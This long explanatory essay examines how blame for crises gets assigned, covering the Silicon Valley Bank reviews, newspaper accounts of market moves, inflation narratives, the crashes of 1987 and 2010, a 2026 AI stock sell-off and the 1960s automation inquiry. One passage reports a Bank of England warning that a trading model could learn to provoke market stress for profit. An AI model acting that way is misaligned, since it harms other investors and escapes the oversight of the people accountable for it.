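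The Fed had supervised Silicon Valley Bank. Seven weeks after the bank collapsed, the Fed published an internal review led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision. The review blamed the bank's managers first, but it also found that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses and had acted too slowly on the ones they found. According to Banking Exchange's *Fed Lists Supervisory Failings in SVB Collapse*, it also concluded that recent policy changes had lowered standards and made supervisors less assertive. Most of those changes were made under Barr's predecessor, Randal Quarles, whose 2019 "tailoring" rule eased requirements for banks of this size, following a 2018 law.

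Michelle Bowman, another member of the Fed's board, asked for an outside investigation. In October 2023 she said that the Fed's internal reviews "have not reached entirely consistent conclusions," according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed's Bowman seeks third-party review of bank failure response* (2023). She also objected that these limited reviews were already driving new regulation (Reg Report, 2023). Her objections were reasonable, since an official who favoured stricter rules had overseen a review that found lax rules partly to blame. Aaron Klein of the Brookings Institution complained that the review did not mention that the bank's chief executive sat on the board of the San Francisco Fed, which supervised the bank. But Bowman had an interest too, because she had voted for the 2019 rule, as The American Prospect (2026) pointed out.

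Bowman became vice chair for supervision in 2025 and hired a consulting firm, Starling Trust Sciences, to conduct the outside review. When she announced the review in an interview, quoted by Schroeder (2026) in *Fed's Bowman says new external review of Silicon Valley Bank failure underway*, she already called the collapse "a failure of supervision and a failure of bank management." Dennis Kelleher, who runs the reform group Better Markets, told American Banker in *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure* that her speeches had already revealed what the report would conclude. Quarles had also done work for Starling, a connection that was questioned in a letter to Bowman on the website of the Senate Banking Committee (2026).

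Bowman announced the first findings in September 2026. According to *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026), Starling concluded that Fed supervisors knew, or should have known, about the bank's weaknesses by March 2022, but that a culture of risk aversion made them feel safer doing nothing than making a mistake. Starling also found that neither the 2018 law nor Quarles had caused the delays. The same source reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren called the report an embarrassing attempt to rewrite history. This first report mostly assessed the conclusions of three earlier government reviews, according to *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026).

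The evidence that the rules did not matter is weaker than the evidence that supervisors were timid. Bowman noted that Quarles had left in October 2021, before the worst weaknesses became apparent, but the rules he wrote stayed in force. Even if those rules did not delay supervisors, they may still have weakened the bank. Barr's staff had calculated that, under the stricter liquidity rule that tailoring removed, the bank would have had about 9% less in easily sold assets than required in December 2022 and 17% less the following February. That rule might have forced the bank to act earlier, but it probably would not have saved the bank once it was about to lose $140 billion in deposits in two days.

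Other investigators examined other possible causes. Senator Richard Blumenthal's staff spent 28 months investigating the bank's auditor, KPMG. Their report for the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, *This Industry Is a Joke* (2025), criticised KPMG for approving the bank's accounts 14 days before the collapse. Starling commissioned an analysis of social media, which many people suspected of causing the run. It found that 96% of the posts about the run appeared after the failure was already inevitable.

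The reviews generally treat the Fed's own interest rate increases as a background condition. That makes sense if the question is why Silicon Valley Bank failed when most other banks survived the same increases. But the increases are an obvious part of the answer if the question is what changed for the bank after 2021. McMurray reports in *Did "inadequate talent" lead to the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank?* that one San Francisco Fed employee told Starling that the bank's managers, after selling their protection against higher rates, had thought inflation was transient and rates were peaking. Fed officials had called inflation transitory for much of 2021.

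### Do central banks shift the blame?

The Fed criticised its own supervisors twice over Silicon Valley Bank, and Bank of England staff published an estimate that complicated the case against the government, so these cases do not show central banks systematically blaming others. But central banks seem more willing to admit to poor supervision than to bad interest rate decisions. In all three of the recent cases, the main official explanations treated interest rates as a background condition. Blame avoidance could explain this, but so could the ordinary habit of treating a condition everyone faced as normal. Four cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

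The Depression is the best evidence that central banks change their account when outsiders hold the data. It is also discouraging, because the apology came in 2002, 39 years after Friedman and Schwartz published. The inflation debate moved much faster. Anyone could download the figures and propose a different split between the causes, so no institution's account could go unchallenged for long.

The Fed chose and pays Starling, an outside firm, but hiring it did not give other outsiders the data. When Bowman announced the first findings, the Fed did not release the full report, and one of Starling's founders said the firm could not share it without its client's permission. In 2023 the official view was that the 2019 rule was a contributing factor. By 2026, after a change of vice chair, the official view was that the rule did not cause the delays, although nobody disputed the main facts about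 the bank's finances.

Starling has since gone somewhat beyond Bowman's summary. Its second report, published on 30 November 2026, describes supervisory problems that recurred under different officials and policies, according to CFi.CN's *美联储报告揭SVB利率风险监管失职根源* (2026). That finding is harder for either party to use against the other. The final report is due in early 2027, and outsiders will be able to judge it much better if the Fed releases the interviews and supervisory records behind it.

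## How do the press and the public settle on a cause?

Newspapers have to explain a stock market fall before trading resumes the next morning, while a central bank can take months to explain a crisis. Most people hear the newspaper's explanation first, and many never read an official one. Stock markets are useful for studying these explanations because large moves happen often and several newspapers cover each one.

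### Explanations before the market reopens

For *What Triggers Stock Market Jumps?* (2021, revised 2025), Baker, Bloom and colleagues collected next-day newspaper articles about more than 8,000 large daily moves in 19 national stock markets. For the United States, they used all 1,179 days between 1900 and 2023 on which the market rose or fell by at least 2.5%. More than 45 trained readers sorted the journalists' explanations into 17 categories, including one for articles that gave none, and could also record a secondary reason. If a journalist gave several reasons without ranking them, the readers treated the first as the main one, so the data probably slightly overstate how much journalists favor a single cause.

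From 1980 to 2023, the Wall Street Journal attributed 35% of the US moves to news about the economy, 14% to company earnings and 12% to monetary policy. It gave no explanation for 11%. Wars and other military actions accounted for 9% of moves since 1900 but only 3% since 1980.

Newspapers often gave different explanations for the same stock market move. When US shares rose by 5% on 26 December 2018, for example, the Wall Street Journal reported that investors were "left scratching their heads", the New York Times pointed to early signs of strong holiday shopping, and the Los Angeles Times offered three explanations, including a planned visit to China by US officials. For moves since 1980, two readers classifying Wall Street Journal articles about the same move chose the same category 78% of the time. Agreement fell to 58% when the comparison covered all the papers, and before 1980 it was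 46%. Random choices would have matched 19% of the time in the later period and 13% in the earlier one.

The explanations follow real events. Journalists credited monetary policy much more often around the Federal Reserve's scheduled meetings. When they attributed a market move to something that should especially affect banks, such as a bailout, bank shares moved more than usual relative to the market. Journalists were also clearer about the cause when much of the day's movement came within a single 15-minute period. A sudden drop just after a bad jobs report is easy to explain because the two are close in time, which is also why people think of the switch as the cause of the light. When debt has built up over ten years, there is no single moment to connect it to a drop. Nearly all of the study's 17 categories are kinds of news, so it cannot show how often journalists mentioned slow-building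 weaknesses.

Journalists also explain market moves that may need no explanation. In a small random sample of days without a large move, more than half of the next-day articles gave a reason for what the market had done, and 43% gave none.

Baker and colleagues also tested whether unclear explanations predict volatility. They combined four measures into a clarity index: how often readers agreed, how confident the journalist sounded, how easy the article was to classify, and whether it gave any reason. Lower clarity was followed by higher volatility over the next five trading days. But once they controlled for earlier volatility, the link shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant. The most likely reason is that a volatile market is harder to explain and also tends to stay volatile. The study's 2021 abstract reported the link without this qualification, and the 2025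 abstract does not mention the link.

### Was the news big enough?

A journalist can identify the right trigger without showing that it was important enough to explain the outcome. In *What Moves Stock Prices?*, Cutler, Poterba and Summers (1988) examined how much of the stock market's movement news can explain. News about the economy, such as unexpected changes in output or inflation, explained about a fifth of the variation in monthly returns, and they had difficulty explaining more than a third by any method.

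They then looked at 49 major events, including elections, wars and the assassination of President Kennedy. The market moved by an average of 1.46% on those days, compared with 0.56% on all days. They chose only events that the New York Times treated as its lead story and linked to the market, which should have exaggerated the effect.

Finally, the economists listed the 50 largest daily market moves since 1946 alongside the New York Times's explanations. A few explanations were convincing, such as President Eisenhower's heart attack in 1955, when the market fell 6.6%. For most of the others, they judged that the news was not particularly important. The newspaper attributed a 5.2% fall in September 1946 to labour unrest in shipping and trucking. Six days earlier, it had reported that there was "no basic reason" for a 6.7% fall.

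When Baker and colleagues classified the same 50 moves, their main cause matched the earlier one 65% of the time, or 80% for moves with above-average clarity. The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Journalists have become better at connecting a move to an event, and the share of US moves without an explanation fell from about 35% to 10% over 90 years. Baker and colleagues expressly leave open whether the events justify the size of the moves.

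Later work has not settled the question. According to CBS News' *What moves stock prices?*, researchers who repeated the 1988 study concluded that large moves had become harder to explain, and could not see how one day's news in October 2008 could have changed the value of all US shares by 5% to 10%. By contrast, *Interpretable Systematic Risk around the Clock* (2026) found that public information triggers most sudden market-wide moves. But a third of the triggers, the largest group, were spillovers from foreign markets, which doesn't explain what moved those markets.

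Price moves in individual companies' stocks are even harder to link to news. *Stock price jumps* (2008) counted seven or eight sudden price moves per stock per day in a sample of 166 US stocks, but only about one news item per company every three days.

A recent experiment suggests why explanations written afterwards sound better than they are. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) tested models that read a day's news and assessed what it meant for each company's shares. The news explained less than 1% of the daily variation specific to each stock, after removing market and sector movements. When a model saw the price move first, its explanations accounted for 15.8%. Some increase was inevitable, since a model that has seen the price rise can pick out the good news. But the explained moves lasted no longer than the unexplained ones, which suggests that the explanations had not identified anything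 more lasting about the companies. Financial journalists also start from the day's result, and most days bring enough good and bad news to explain either a rise or a fall.

### How the public explained inflation

The inflation of 2021 to 2023 allows a direct comparison of public and expert explanations. In November 2021, when US inflation had reached 6.2%, Andre, Haaland and colleagues (*Narratives about the Macroeconomy*, 2026) asked 1,029 American households and 111 academic economists to write in their own words what had caused it. Research assistants turned each answer into a diagram with arrows from causes to effects.

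The economists named 3.3 causes on average, and the households named 2.5. About a third of the household explanations fell into groups that often blamed only the pandemic, only government mismanagement or only corporate greed.

| Cause named | Households | Economists |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain problems | 30% | 58% |
| Government spending | 17% | 50% |
| Loose monetary policy | 5% | 38% |
| Government mismanagement | 32% | 1% |
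| Price gouging | 8% | 0% |
| Both supply and demand, among those who named either | 34% | 77% |

Respondents' politics influenced the cause they chose. Republican-leaning respondents were 38 percentage points more likely than Democratic-leaning ones to blame government mismanagement, while Democratic-leaning respondents were 26 points more likely to name the pandemic. In Stone's terms, Republican-leaning respondents tended to tell a story about carelessness and Democratic-leaning respondents a story about an accident.

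The households named fewer causes, but they were not necessarily more wrong about the main one. They mentioned supply more often than demand, and Bernanke and Blanchard later attributed most of the surge to shocks such as shortages and energy prices. The households mostly left out how the causes worked together. People who regularly followed news about inflation named more causes and more often mentioned both supply and demand, so news coverage can broaden an explanation as well as narrow it.

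Andre and colleagues then tested whether a supplied explanation changes what people expect. In April 2022, some respondents read that inflation had risen because people were spending money they had saved during the pandemic, others read about the energy crisis, and a control group read neither. Both explanations came from real economists, and neither mentioned the future. Immediately after reading, the savings group expected inflation over the coming year to be 0.7 percentage points lower than the control group did, presumably because savings run out. The difference was still 0.6 points the next day, when about 41% of the savings group included savings in their own explanation of inflation, compared with 3% of the control group. The energy explanation had no detectable effect on expectations, perhaps because the war in Ukraine had already made energy prices a familiar worry.

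Another experiment shows that an explanation can affect how people interpret later evidence. Respondents read that either government spending or the energy crisis had raised inflation, then saw a professional forecast that government spending would either rise by 6% or fall by 4%. Among people who had read about spending, the high forecast raised expected inflation by 1.8 points more than the low one. Among those who had read about energy, the difference was only 0.3 points and not statistically significant. Both groups accepted the forecast and changed their expectations about spending, but only the first thought it mattered for inflation. If something similar happens after a disaster, people who have settled on one cause may accept new facts about another and still see no reason to change their minds.

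### Who wins a framing contest?

Most of the people in these surveys had little to gain from one explanation or another, but after a disaster some people's jobs depend on which explanation is accepted. The political scientists Boin, 't Hart and McConnell (2008), in *Conclusions: the politics of crisis exploitation*, describe framing contests over how serious an event was, what caused it, who was responsible and what should change.

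A government usually gains if the public blames a disaster on bad luck or an outside attack, because its policies survive and its leaders have a chance to look competent. Opposition parties and campaigners gain if the public blames bad policy, because they can then press for a reform they already wanted. When the Elbe flooded in Germany in 2002, there was no serious argument about blame, and the governing coalition won the election a few weeks later.

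Officials who cannot claim bad luck may gain from spreading the blame. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, Michael Brown had to resign as head of the US emergency agency. The following February, a House committee called the disaster a national failure at every level. Boin, 't Hart and McConnell note that this finding probably relieved any agency or official who had feared being singled out. An inquiry that names many causes may be accurate and still suit the people it criticises.

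If warnings come to light, the argument often centers on whether they reached senior leaders. If they didn't, blame shifts to the officials who failed to pass them on. If leaders received the warnings and ignored them, the dispute can itself become a political crisis.

How leaders respond to criticism may also affect how much it damages them. The Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 killed tourists from Sweden, Finland and Norway, and all three governments were criticized for their response. Sweden's prime minister and foreign minister tried to deflect the blame and lost standing. Leaders in Finland and Norway admitted errors and escaped serious damage. Sweden had also lost far more people than the other two countries, so admitting mistakes may not explain the whole difference.

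Leaders were damaged in seven of the book's 14 crises, escaped damage in five and came out stronger in two. The editors did not choose the cases as a representative sample, and they regard the outcomes as unpredictable. In a 2009 article on 15 crises, the same three authors suggested that leaders tend to do better if people accept that the crisis had an outside cause, if they have not been in office long, and if experts rather than politicians run the inquiry.

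### Does a first explanation survive correction?

People can keep relying on information after it has been withdrawn, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In experiments that Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert published in 1994, people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message reported that someone had left oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later correction stated that the closet had been empty. Many participants remembered the correction but still drew on the paint and gas to answer questions about the fire, such as why there had been so much smoke.

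The correction worked much better when it came with another cause, such as evidence of arson. People seem reluctant to give up an explanation if that leaves them with none. Journalists who withdraw an early claim that AI caused a harm, as some reports did after the 2026 strike in Minab, Iran, may therefore need to report what else could have caused it.

Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky combined 32 studies in 2020 and found that, on average, corrections removed most but not all of the influence of false information. Corrections worked less well if people had heard the false claim several times or if the correction came late, and both are common after a disaster.

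These results are hard to apply to politics because readers of the warehouse story had no stake in it, and the correction came from the same source as the mistake, whereas in politics it often comes from an opponent. A study led by Stephan Lewandowsky found that Germans and Australians discounted retracted reports about the 2003 Iraq war, while Americans did not. The researchers linked this to greater suspicion in Germany and Australia about the motives for the war.

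The inflation experiments are limited because they measured effects after one day, and only 1,329 of the 2,397 people in the April experiment completed the follow-up survey. Some participants may have repeated what they had just read. Events can also quickly replace an explanation. Almost nobody in the surveys mentioned the conflict between Russia and Ukraine as a cause of inflation in January 2022, but 28% did in March, after the invasion. The Spanish government blamed the Basque separatist group ETA for the Madrid train bombings of March 2004, and lost an election three days after the bombings as evidence pointed to Islamist militants.

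The ETA claim was false, so the evidence could refute it. Public accounts of disasters with many causes are harder to correct, because the first cause people hear about is often a real one. The Chernobyl operators made serious mistakes, so the international advisers who revised their account in 1992 could not just withdraw what they had published about the operators. They had to persuade people that the reactor's design and the organisations behind it mattered more. The experiments on retracted information did not test that kind of correction.

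## What gets blamed when computers trade in a crash?

Newspapers mostly attribute market moves to the day's news, but when computers do much of the selling, the trading itself becomes a possible cause. After sudden market moves in 1987, 2010 and 2014, investigators had to decide how much it had contributed. The programs followed fixed rules and had little in common with today's AI, but these cases are the best precedents for a crash in which AI systems trade.

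### Black Monday and portfolio insurance

On Monday 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of leading US shares fell by 22.6%, still its largest one-day percentage fall. President Ronald Reagan set up a task force under Nicholas Brady, the chairman of a New York investment bank, and gave it 60 days to report. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988) set out to find what had turned downward pressure on prices into a collapse, regardless of what had caused the pressure. It agreed that the budget and trade deficits deserved attention, but left them to others. An inquiry with that scope was likely to find its answer in how the markets worked.

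The task force gave the largest role to portfolio insurance, a trading strategy rather than an insurance policy. Pension funds used it to profit from rising prices while limiting their losses if prices fell. A computer model set how much of the fund to hold in shares at each level of the market. Suppose a fund has 80 in shares and 20 in cash, and the market falls by 10%. The shares are now worth 72 and the whole fund 92. If the model's target at that level is only 60% in shares, the fund has to sell about 17. Other funds with similar models sell too, pushing the price down again and triggering more selling.

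Most of these funds sold index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index, because that was quicker and cheaper than selling the shares. Other traders, called index arbitrageurs, then bought the futures at the lower price and sold the matching shares, which spread the selling from the futures market in Chicago to the stock market in New York.

According to the task force, the triggers were two pieces of news on 14 October: a trade deficit about $1.5 billion larger than expected, and a bill in Congress to remove tax benefits for corporate takeovers. Prices fell, which led portfolio insurers to sell. More aggressive traders saw that the insurers would have to keep selling and sold ahead of them. On 19 October three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of shares, out of about $21 billion traded on the New York Stock Exchange, and futures equivalent to another $2.8 billion.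 The task force also thought that portfolio insurance had helped push prices up beforehand, because fund managers who felt protected had bought more shares.

### The rival reports

Regulators and exchanges published their own reports. *October 19* (Grundfest, 1988) lists nine government documents and four from exchanges and dealers in its bibliography, and reprints an article by the law professor Roberta Karmel comparing studies of the crash. Karmel, who was a director of the New York Stock Exchange, named the article after *Rashomon*, a film in which four witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same crime. Karmel judged all the studies biased, though not necessarily wrong.

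| Who reported | Its stake | Its view of futures and computerised selling |
|---|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Regulated shares | Not the sole cause, but significant in speeding up and worsening the fall |
| Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) | Regulated futures | Did not start the selling. It blamed one mutual fund's early sale of nearly 17.5 million shares, and also singled out portfolio insurance |
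| Chicago Mercantile Exchange | Ran the main futures market | Futures did not lead the fall. Portfolio insurance added to the selling, but its users had now learned its flaw |
| New York Stock Exchange | Ran the main stock market | Futures may have encouraged institutions to count on a quick escape |
| General Accounting Office | Congress's auditors | Took no position on how much they mattered |

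The Chicago exchange had appointed a panel of economists. The panel's chairman, Merton Miller, said that "the crash did not originate in Chicago" and compared it to a bank run that had hit both markets at once, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Index Futures Did Not Cause Crash, Panel Says*. The panel recommended no changes to trading.

The Los Angeles Times' *CFTC Study Fails to Link Index Arbitrage to Crash* reported the futures regulator's finding that index arbitrage made up only about 9% of selling on the New York exchange on the day of the crash, less than usual. That figure excludes most portfolio insurance selling, which took place in futures. The low share is also what one would expect from the Brady task force's account, in which New York's automated order system stopped being useful to arbitrageurs around midday and the stock and futures markets then stopped moving together.

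These disagreements were partly about who should regulate what. The Brady task force concluded that shares and futures were one market and that one agency should oversee the issues they shared, preferably the Federal Reserve, which declined. The SEC's commissioners voted 3 to 2 to ask for more authority over futures, while the CFTC defended the existing system. Karmel noticed that nobody had held Congress or the administration responsible for the nation's debts, although the reports agreed that the crash had no single cause. The summary in GAO's *Financial Markets* (1988) lists macroeconomic, political, psychological and trading factors together.

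### Markets without the programs

In *The International Crash of October 1987*, the economist Richard Roll (1988) compared 23 national stock markets. That month, 19 of them fell by more than 20%, and the American fall was the fifth smallest in local currency. Countries with computer-directed trading tended to have smaller falls, the opposite of what we would expect if American trading programs were the main cause. The best predictor of a country's fall was how strongly its market had responded to world market movements between 1981 and September 1987.

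This is strong evidence against portfolio insurance as a sufficient explanation, much as bank failures in Denmark were evidence against purely American explanations of the 2008 crisis. *Price volatility, international market links, and their implications for regulatory policies*, Roll's 1989 follow-up, draws the same conclusion about explanations that depend on one country's economy. But Roll's best predictor explains why some markets fell further than others, not what moved the world market.

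American selling could also have spread abroad. Several Asian markets fell on 19 October before New York opened, but New York had already fallen sharply the week before. Shiller, Kon-Ya and Tsutsui surveyed Japanese institutional investors for *Investor Behavior in the October 1987 Stock Market Crash* (1988) and found that they had been thinking mainly about the fall in American share prices. Japan was among the last markets to fall, so the survey does not show what moved the rest of Asia.

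Yale economist Robert Shiller also surveyed American investors just after the crash. In Shiller (1988), *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions*, only 5.5% of institutional investors said they used portfolio insurance, while 10.2% had some policy of selling when prices fell. About 10% of wealthy individuals had such a policy too, without any computer model. Shiller therefore argued that portfolio insurance mostly formalised what cautious investors already did, so the volume of insured selling overstates how much selling would have been avoided without it, because some of the same people would have sold anyway.

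In Shiller's survey, none of the 605 individual investors and only 3 of the 284 institutions mentioned the takeover tax bill that the task force had called a trigger. This is weaker evidence against the task force than it seems, because the bill was apparently not among the news stories Shiller listed, so people would have had to write it in, and a trigger needs to move only a few large sellers. Shiller's explanation was that investors were unusually ready to believe in a crash. About a third of the individuals and half of the institutions said they had thought or talked about 1929 in the days before. Shiller admitted that nobody had measured such moods well enough to establish their importance.

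The authorities could act without settling any of this, because a trading halt interrupts frightened people as well as programs. In May 1988 a group of senior officials proposed closing all the markets for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points, and for two hours if it fell 400. The exchanges adopted these halts, known as circuit breakers, that October.

### The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices over 60% above or below those of moments before, some at a penny a share and some at $100,000, according to passages of the official report that TraderPlanet reprinted. SEC and CFTC staff published preliminary findings on 18 May and final ones on 30 September, as the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* records.

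The staff described a nervous market, with bad news from Europe and few buyers. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 index), worth about $4.1 billion, to protect the shares it owned. Its program aimed to account for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or speed. High-speed trading firms bought some of the contracts and soon began reselling them to one another. That raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second stretch, the high-speed firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The program finished in 20 minutes, while an earlier one of similar size by the same company had taken more than five hours.

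In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton (2010) described how nervous the market was before the sale and concluded that "there was no one culprit". But the press blamed the sale. Rooney's (2010) news story was headlined *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, and The Economist's *What caused the flash crash?* (2010) blamed "One big, bad trade". CNNMoney (2010) noted that the seller, widely reported to be Waddell & Reed, said it had not meant to disrupt the market, and that the staff had made no specific recommendations.

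The companies involved took much the same sides as they had in 1987. The FIA Principal Traders Group (2010), which represents firms that trade with their own money, including high-speed traders, welcomed the report. Its members had reason to be pleased, since most of the attention was on a mutual fund company. CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange where the contracts traded, replied that its markets had worked properly and that the sale was ordinary hedging. The 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program ran.

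Those percentages aren't evidence that the sale was harmless, because the program was designed to stay near 9% of trading volume however much damage it did. Much of the remaining volume came from high-speed firms passing the same contracts back and forth, whereas the fund company needed buyers who would keep them.

Andrei Kirilenko, a former chief economist of the CFTC, Albert Kyle, who had worked on the staff of the Brady task force, and two colleagues examined records that identified every trading account. They found that high-speed traders had not triggered the crash, but had made prices swing more by trading much as they had on the previous three days despite such heavy selling. By this account, the firms contributed to the crash without changing their behaviour or breaking a rule, which makes them awkward to blame.

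### Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. They alleged that on the day of the crash he used a program to place large sell orders he never intended to carry out. The program kept moving the orders out of buyers' reach, giving the false impression that many people wanted to sell, a practice known as spoofing. The CFTC also brought a case, though the 2010 report its staff had helped write did not mention him. Its enforcement chief said Sarao was at least significantly responsible for an imbalance in orders that was one of the conditions behind the crash. Many newspapers reported this as a claim that he had caused the crash.

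The evidence that Sarao caused the crash is poor. Prosecutors said he switched the program off at 2:40 p.m., shortly before the steepest fall, and he had used similar methods on many days when nothing crashed. Academic studies of the crash have favoured the 2010 explanation, a large and badly handled sale in a fragile market, and found it very unlikely that his orders could have caused the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and spoofing, so no court had to decide whether he caused it.

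The investigators' purpose and the records they examined were most of what changed between 2010 and 2015. The 2010 staff were reconstructing a sequence of trades, which could include legal ones. An outside trader later went through the day's order records, including the cancelled orders, and reported a suspicious pattern to the CFTC. Prosecutors need a person who intended to do something illegal, so they could not charge the mutual fund company for a careless choice of settings or the high-speed firms for trading as usual. Congress had also outlawed spoofing by name in July 2010, two months after the crash. The prosecutors' account stopped at a deliberate act, as Union Carbide's account of Bhopal had.

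### The bond market swing of 2014

US government bonds, known as Treasuries, are among the most heavily traded assets in the world. On 15 October 2014 the yield on the ten-year bond swung by 0.37 percentage points and closed only 0.06 below where it had opened. Much of the movement came in the twelve minutes after 9:33 a.m., and no news was nearly large enough to explain it. Automated firms did more than half of the trading.

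In July 2015, staff from the Treasury, the Federal Reserve Board, the New York Fed, the SEC and the CFTC reported on a day of volatility in the Treasury market. The law firm Proskauer quoted them as finding no "clear, single cause." The Treasury announced that several developments helped explain the conditions that day. The Center for Financial Stability's *Regulators Issue Joint Staff Report on Volatility in Treasury Markets* lists among them changes in investors' positions and views of global risk, a shortage of standing offers to buy and sell, and changes in order flow.

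The staff mainly proposed more research. Five years later, the Fed economists Harkrader and Puglia (2020) were still responding to the call for "further study" in *Retrospective*, which analyzes how mortgage securities traded that day. One practical change came in 2017, when brokers had to start reporting their Treasury trades to an industry regulator.

The finding that the bond market swing had many causes probably made it easier for regulators to wait, but naming a culprit might not have changed much. After the flash crash, the SEC approved trading halts for individual shares in June 2010, more than three months before the final report. The halts addressed a visible problem for ordinary investors, who had sold shares for pennies. The bond market swing mostly affected professionals, left no obvious victims and was the responsibility of five agencies.

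### AI as a trader and as an investment

AI could play a part in a crash by doing the selling, as trading programs did in 1987, or by being what people had invested in, as American mortgages were in 2008. A headline that AI caused a crash could mean either one, and the remedies have little in common.

In an April 2025 report on AI in the financial system, the Bank of England warned that firms relying on similar models might all take the same positions and sell at the same time, as happened with portfolio insurance. It also raised the newer possibility that a model could learn that it profits from market stress and act to make stress more likely. An investigator would find this hard to establish, because trading records identify the account behind an order, and in some markets the algorithm, but not why a model sold. Sarao's cancelled orders implied intent because he had asked for software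 that behaved that way. If a model learned the same tactic by itself, prosecutors would have no obvious person to accuse of intent, and might instead charge whoever had failed to supervise it.

The sell-off of 5 November 2026 concerned AI as an investment. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, reported that the S&P 500 fell 4.4% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq 5.5%. Shares in AI chipmakers fell much further, with Advanced Micro Devices down 15% at one point. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) listed worries that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections might slow data centre construction, that construction was already running late, that financing looked uncertain and that the spending might not pay off. The cost of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, reached a record.

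Other outlets gave shorter lists. Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, stressed that voters had rejected data centres two days earlier. Fitzgerald (2026), in *AI fears overtake Democratic sweep as Nasdaq enters correction territory*, pointed to expected regulation and oversight by Congress. CBS News' *Stocks crater as investors recoil from tech companies amid AI risks* (2026) pointed to the Democratic wins. KIRO 7's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) cited both the cost of AI infrastructure and possible regulation.

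The election is a plausible trigger. The bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk around 30% of the American data-centre capacity expected in 2028. But investors had a full trading day between the vote and the sell-off, so the vote alone does not explain why they sold on the Thursday. The Nasdaq had already lost about 7% from its October record before that day began, and ended the day about 12% below it. People who remember the whole decline as a reaction to the midterms will be blaming the election for earlier losses.

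Later that month, the Bank of England reported in its Financial Stability Report that the largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, and it called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque." Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in a company that then buys its chips. The Bank warned that such links make trouble in one place more likely to spread, and that share prices depended on AI delivering the expected profits. It did not offer this weakness as an explanation for the sell-off, and such a weakness can exist for years without a crash.

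### If the losses spread

If the losses reached lenders, pension funds and then the wider economy, there would be at least five explanations, and all of them could be partly true.

| Explanation | Who would probably favour it | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Voters and politicians blocked data centres | AI companies and opponents of regulation | Large losses before the vote, or at firms that did not need new sites |
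| AI companies spent too much | Investors who lost money | Profits that were arriving as forecast until credit dried up |
| Lenders hid the risks in complicated deals | Supporters of stricter financial rules | Heavy losses at companies with little debt |
| Regulators saw the danger and did too little | Opposition parties | Evidence that they lacked the power to act |
| Trading programs turned a fall into a collapse | Exchanges' rivals and critics of automation | A slow decline over many weeks |

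Roll's comparison with other countries would be harder to use here. Chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea sell to American data centres, so their shares would fall whether investors feared American voters or had lost faith in AI. A better test would be to compare American companies that depend on new construction with those that depend on borrowed money.

The speed of the fall would probably influence which cause gets blamed. If most of the damage came in one afternoon, market regulators would investigate it with trading records and tend to find causes in trading. If losses built up over a year, banking supervisors and committees of Congress would get involved and look at debt. In either case, the Bank of England's warnings would make it difficult for officials to say that nobody could have known, and the argument would move to who had read them. If the 1987 reports are a guide, investigators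 who work for a government will be slower to examine that government's own part, such as how much it encouraged the building boom.

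## Will job losses caused by AI be recognised?

Job losses caused by a new technology build up over years at many employers, often while the economy is changing for other reasons. Unlike a market crash, they have no date, and no accident board investigates them. The United States did once hold an official inquiry into whether machines were putting people out of work, and it mainly favoured another explanation.

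### Automation or weak demand?

US unemployment reached about 7% in early 1961. In March, William McChesney Martin, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress that much of it was structural, meaning that many unemployed people had skills that a changing economy no longer needed, or needed somewhere else. If so, extra spending would mostly raise prices. Walter Heller, who led President Kennedy's Council of Economic Advisers, told the same committee that the cause was weak demand, with people, firms and the government buying too little to keep everyone employed. Martin had a conflict of interest, as central bankers often do, because his explanation reduced the pressure on the Fed to cut interest rates.

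In 1964 Congress cut taxes, as Heller had urged, and set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress. Its members included the union leader Walter Reuther, the IBM chairman Thomas Watson Jr. and the economist Robert Solow. Their report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), concluded that faster technological progress had not caused the high unemployment of the previous decade. The commission blamed a combination of rising productivity, a growing labour force and too little growth in demand. It accepted that machines displaced particular workers, but said that "technology eliminates jobs, not work", a phrase economists still quote.

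By the time the report came out, unemployment had fallen below 4%, which was strong evidence against the simplest form of Martin's explanation. If most of the unemployed had lacked usable skills, employers would have run out of people to hire while unemployment was still high.

The fall in unemployment did not prove that automation had put nobody out of work. Suppose that output per worker grows by 3% a year and the labour force by 1.5%. Output then has to grow by about 4.5% a year to keep unemployment steady, and if it grows by only 3.5%, roughly 1% of the labour force becomes unemployed each year. Either faster growth in demand or slower growth in productivity would prevent that. Each factor therefore passes the counterfactual test, and their attributable shares add up to far more than 100%. The commission had a good reason to stress demand, because the government could raise it and hardly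 anyone wanted to slow productivity. That reason supports the choice of remedy, but it does not show how much automation contributed to unemployment.

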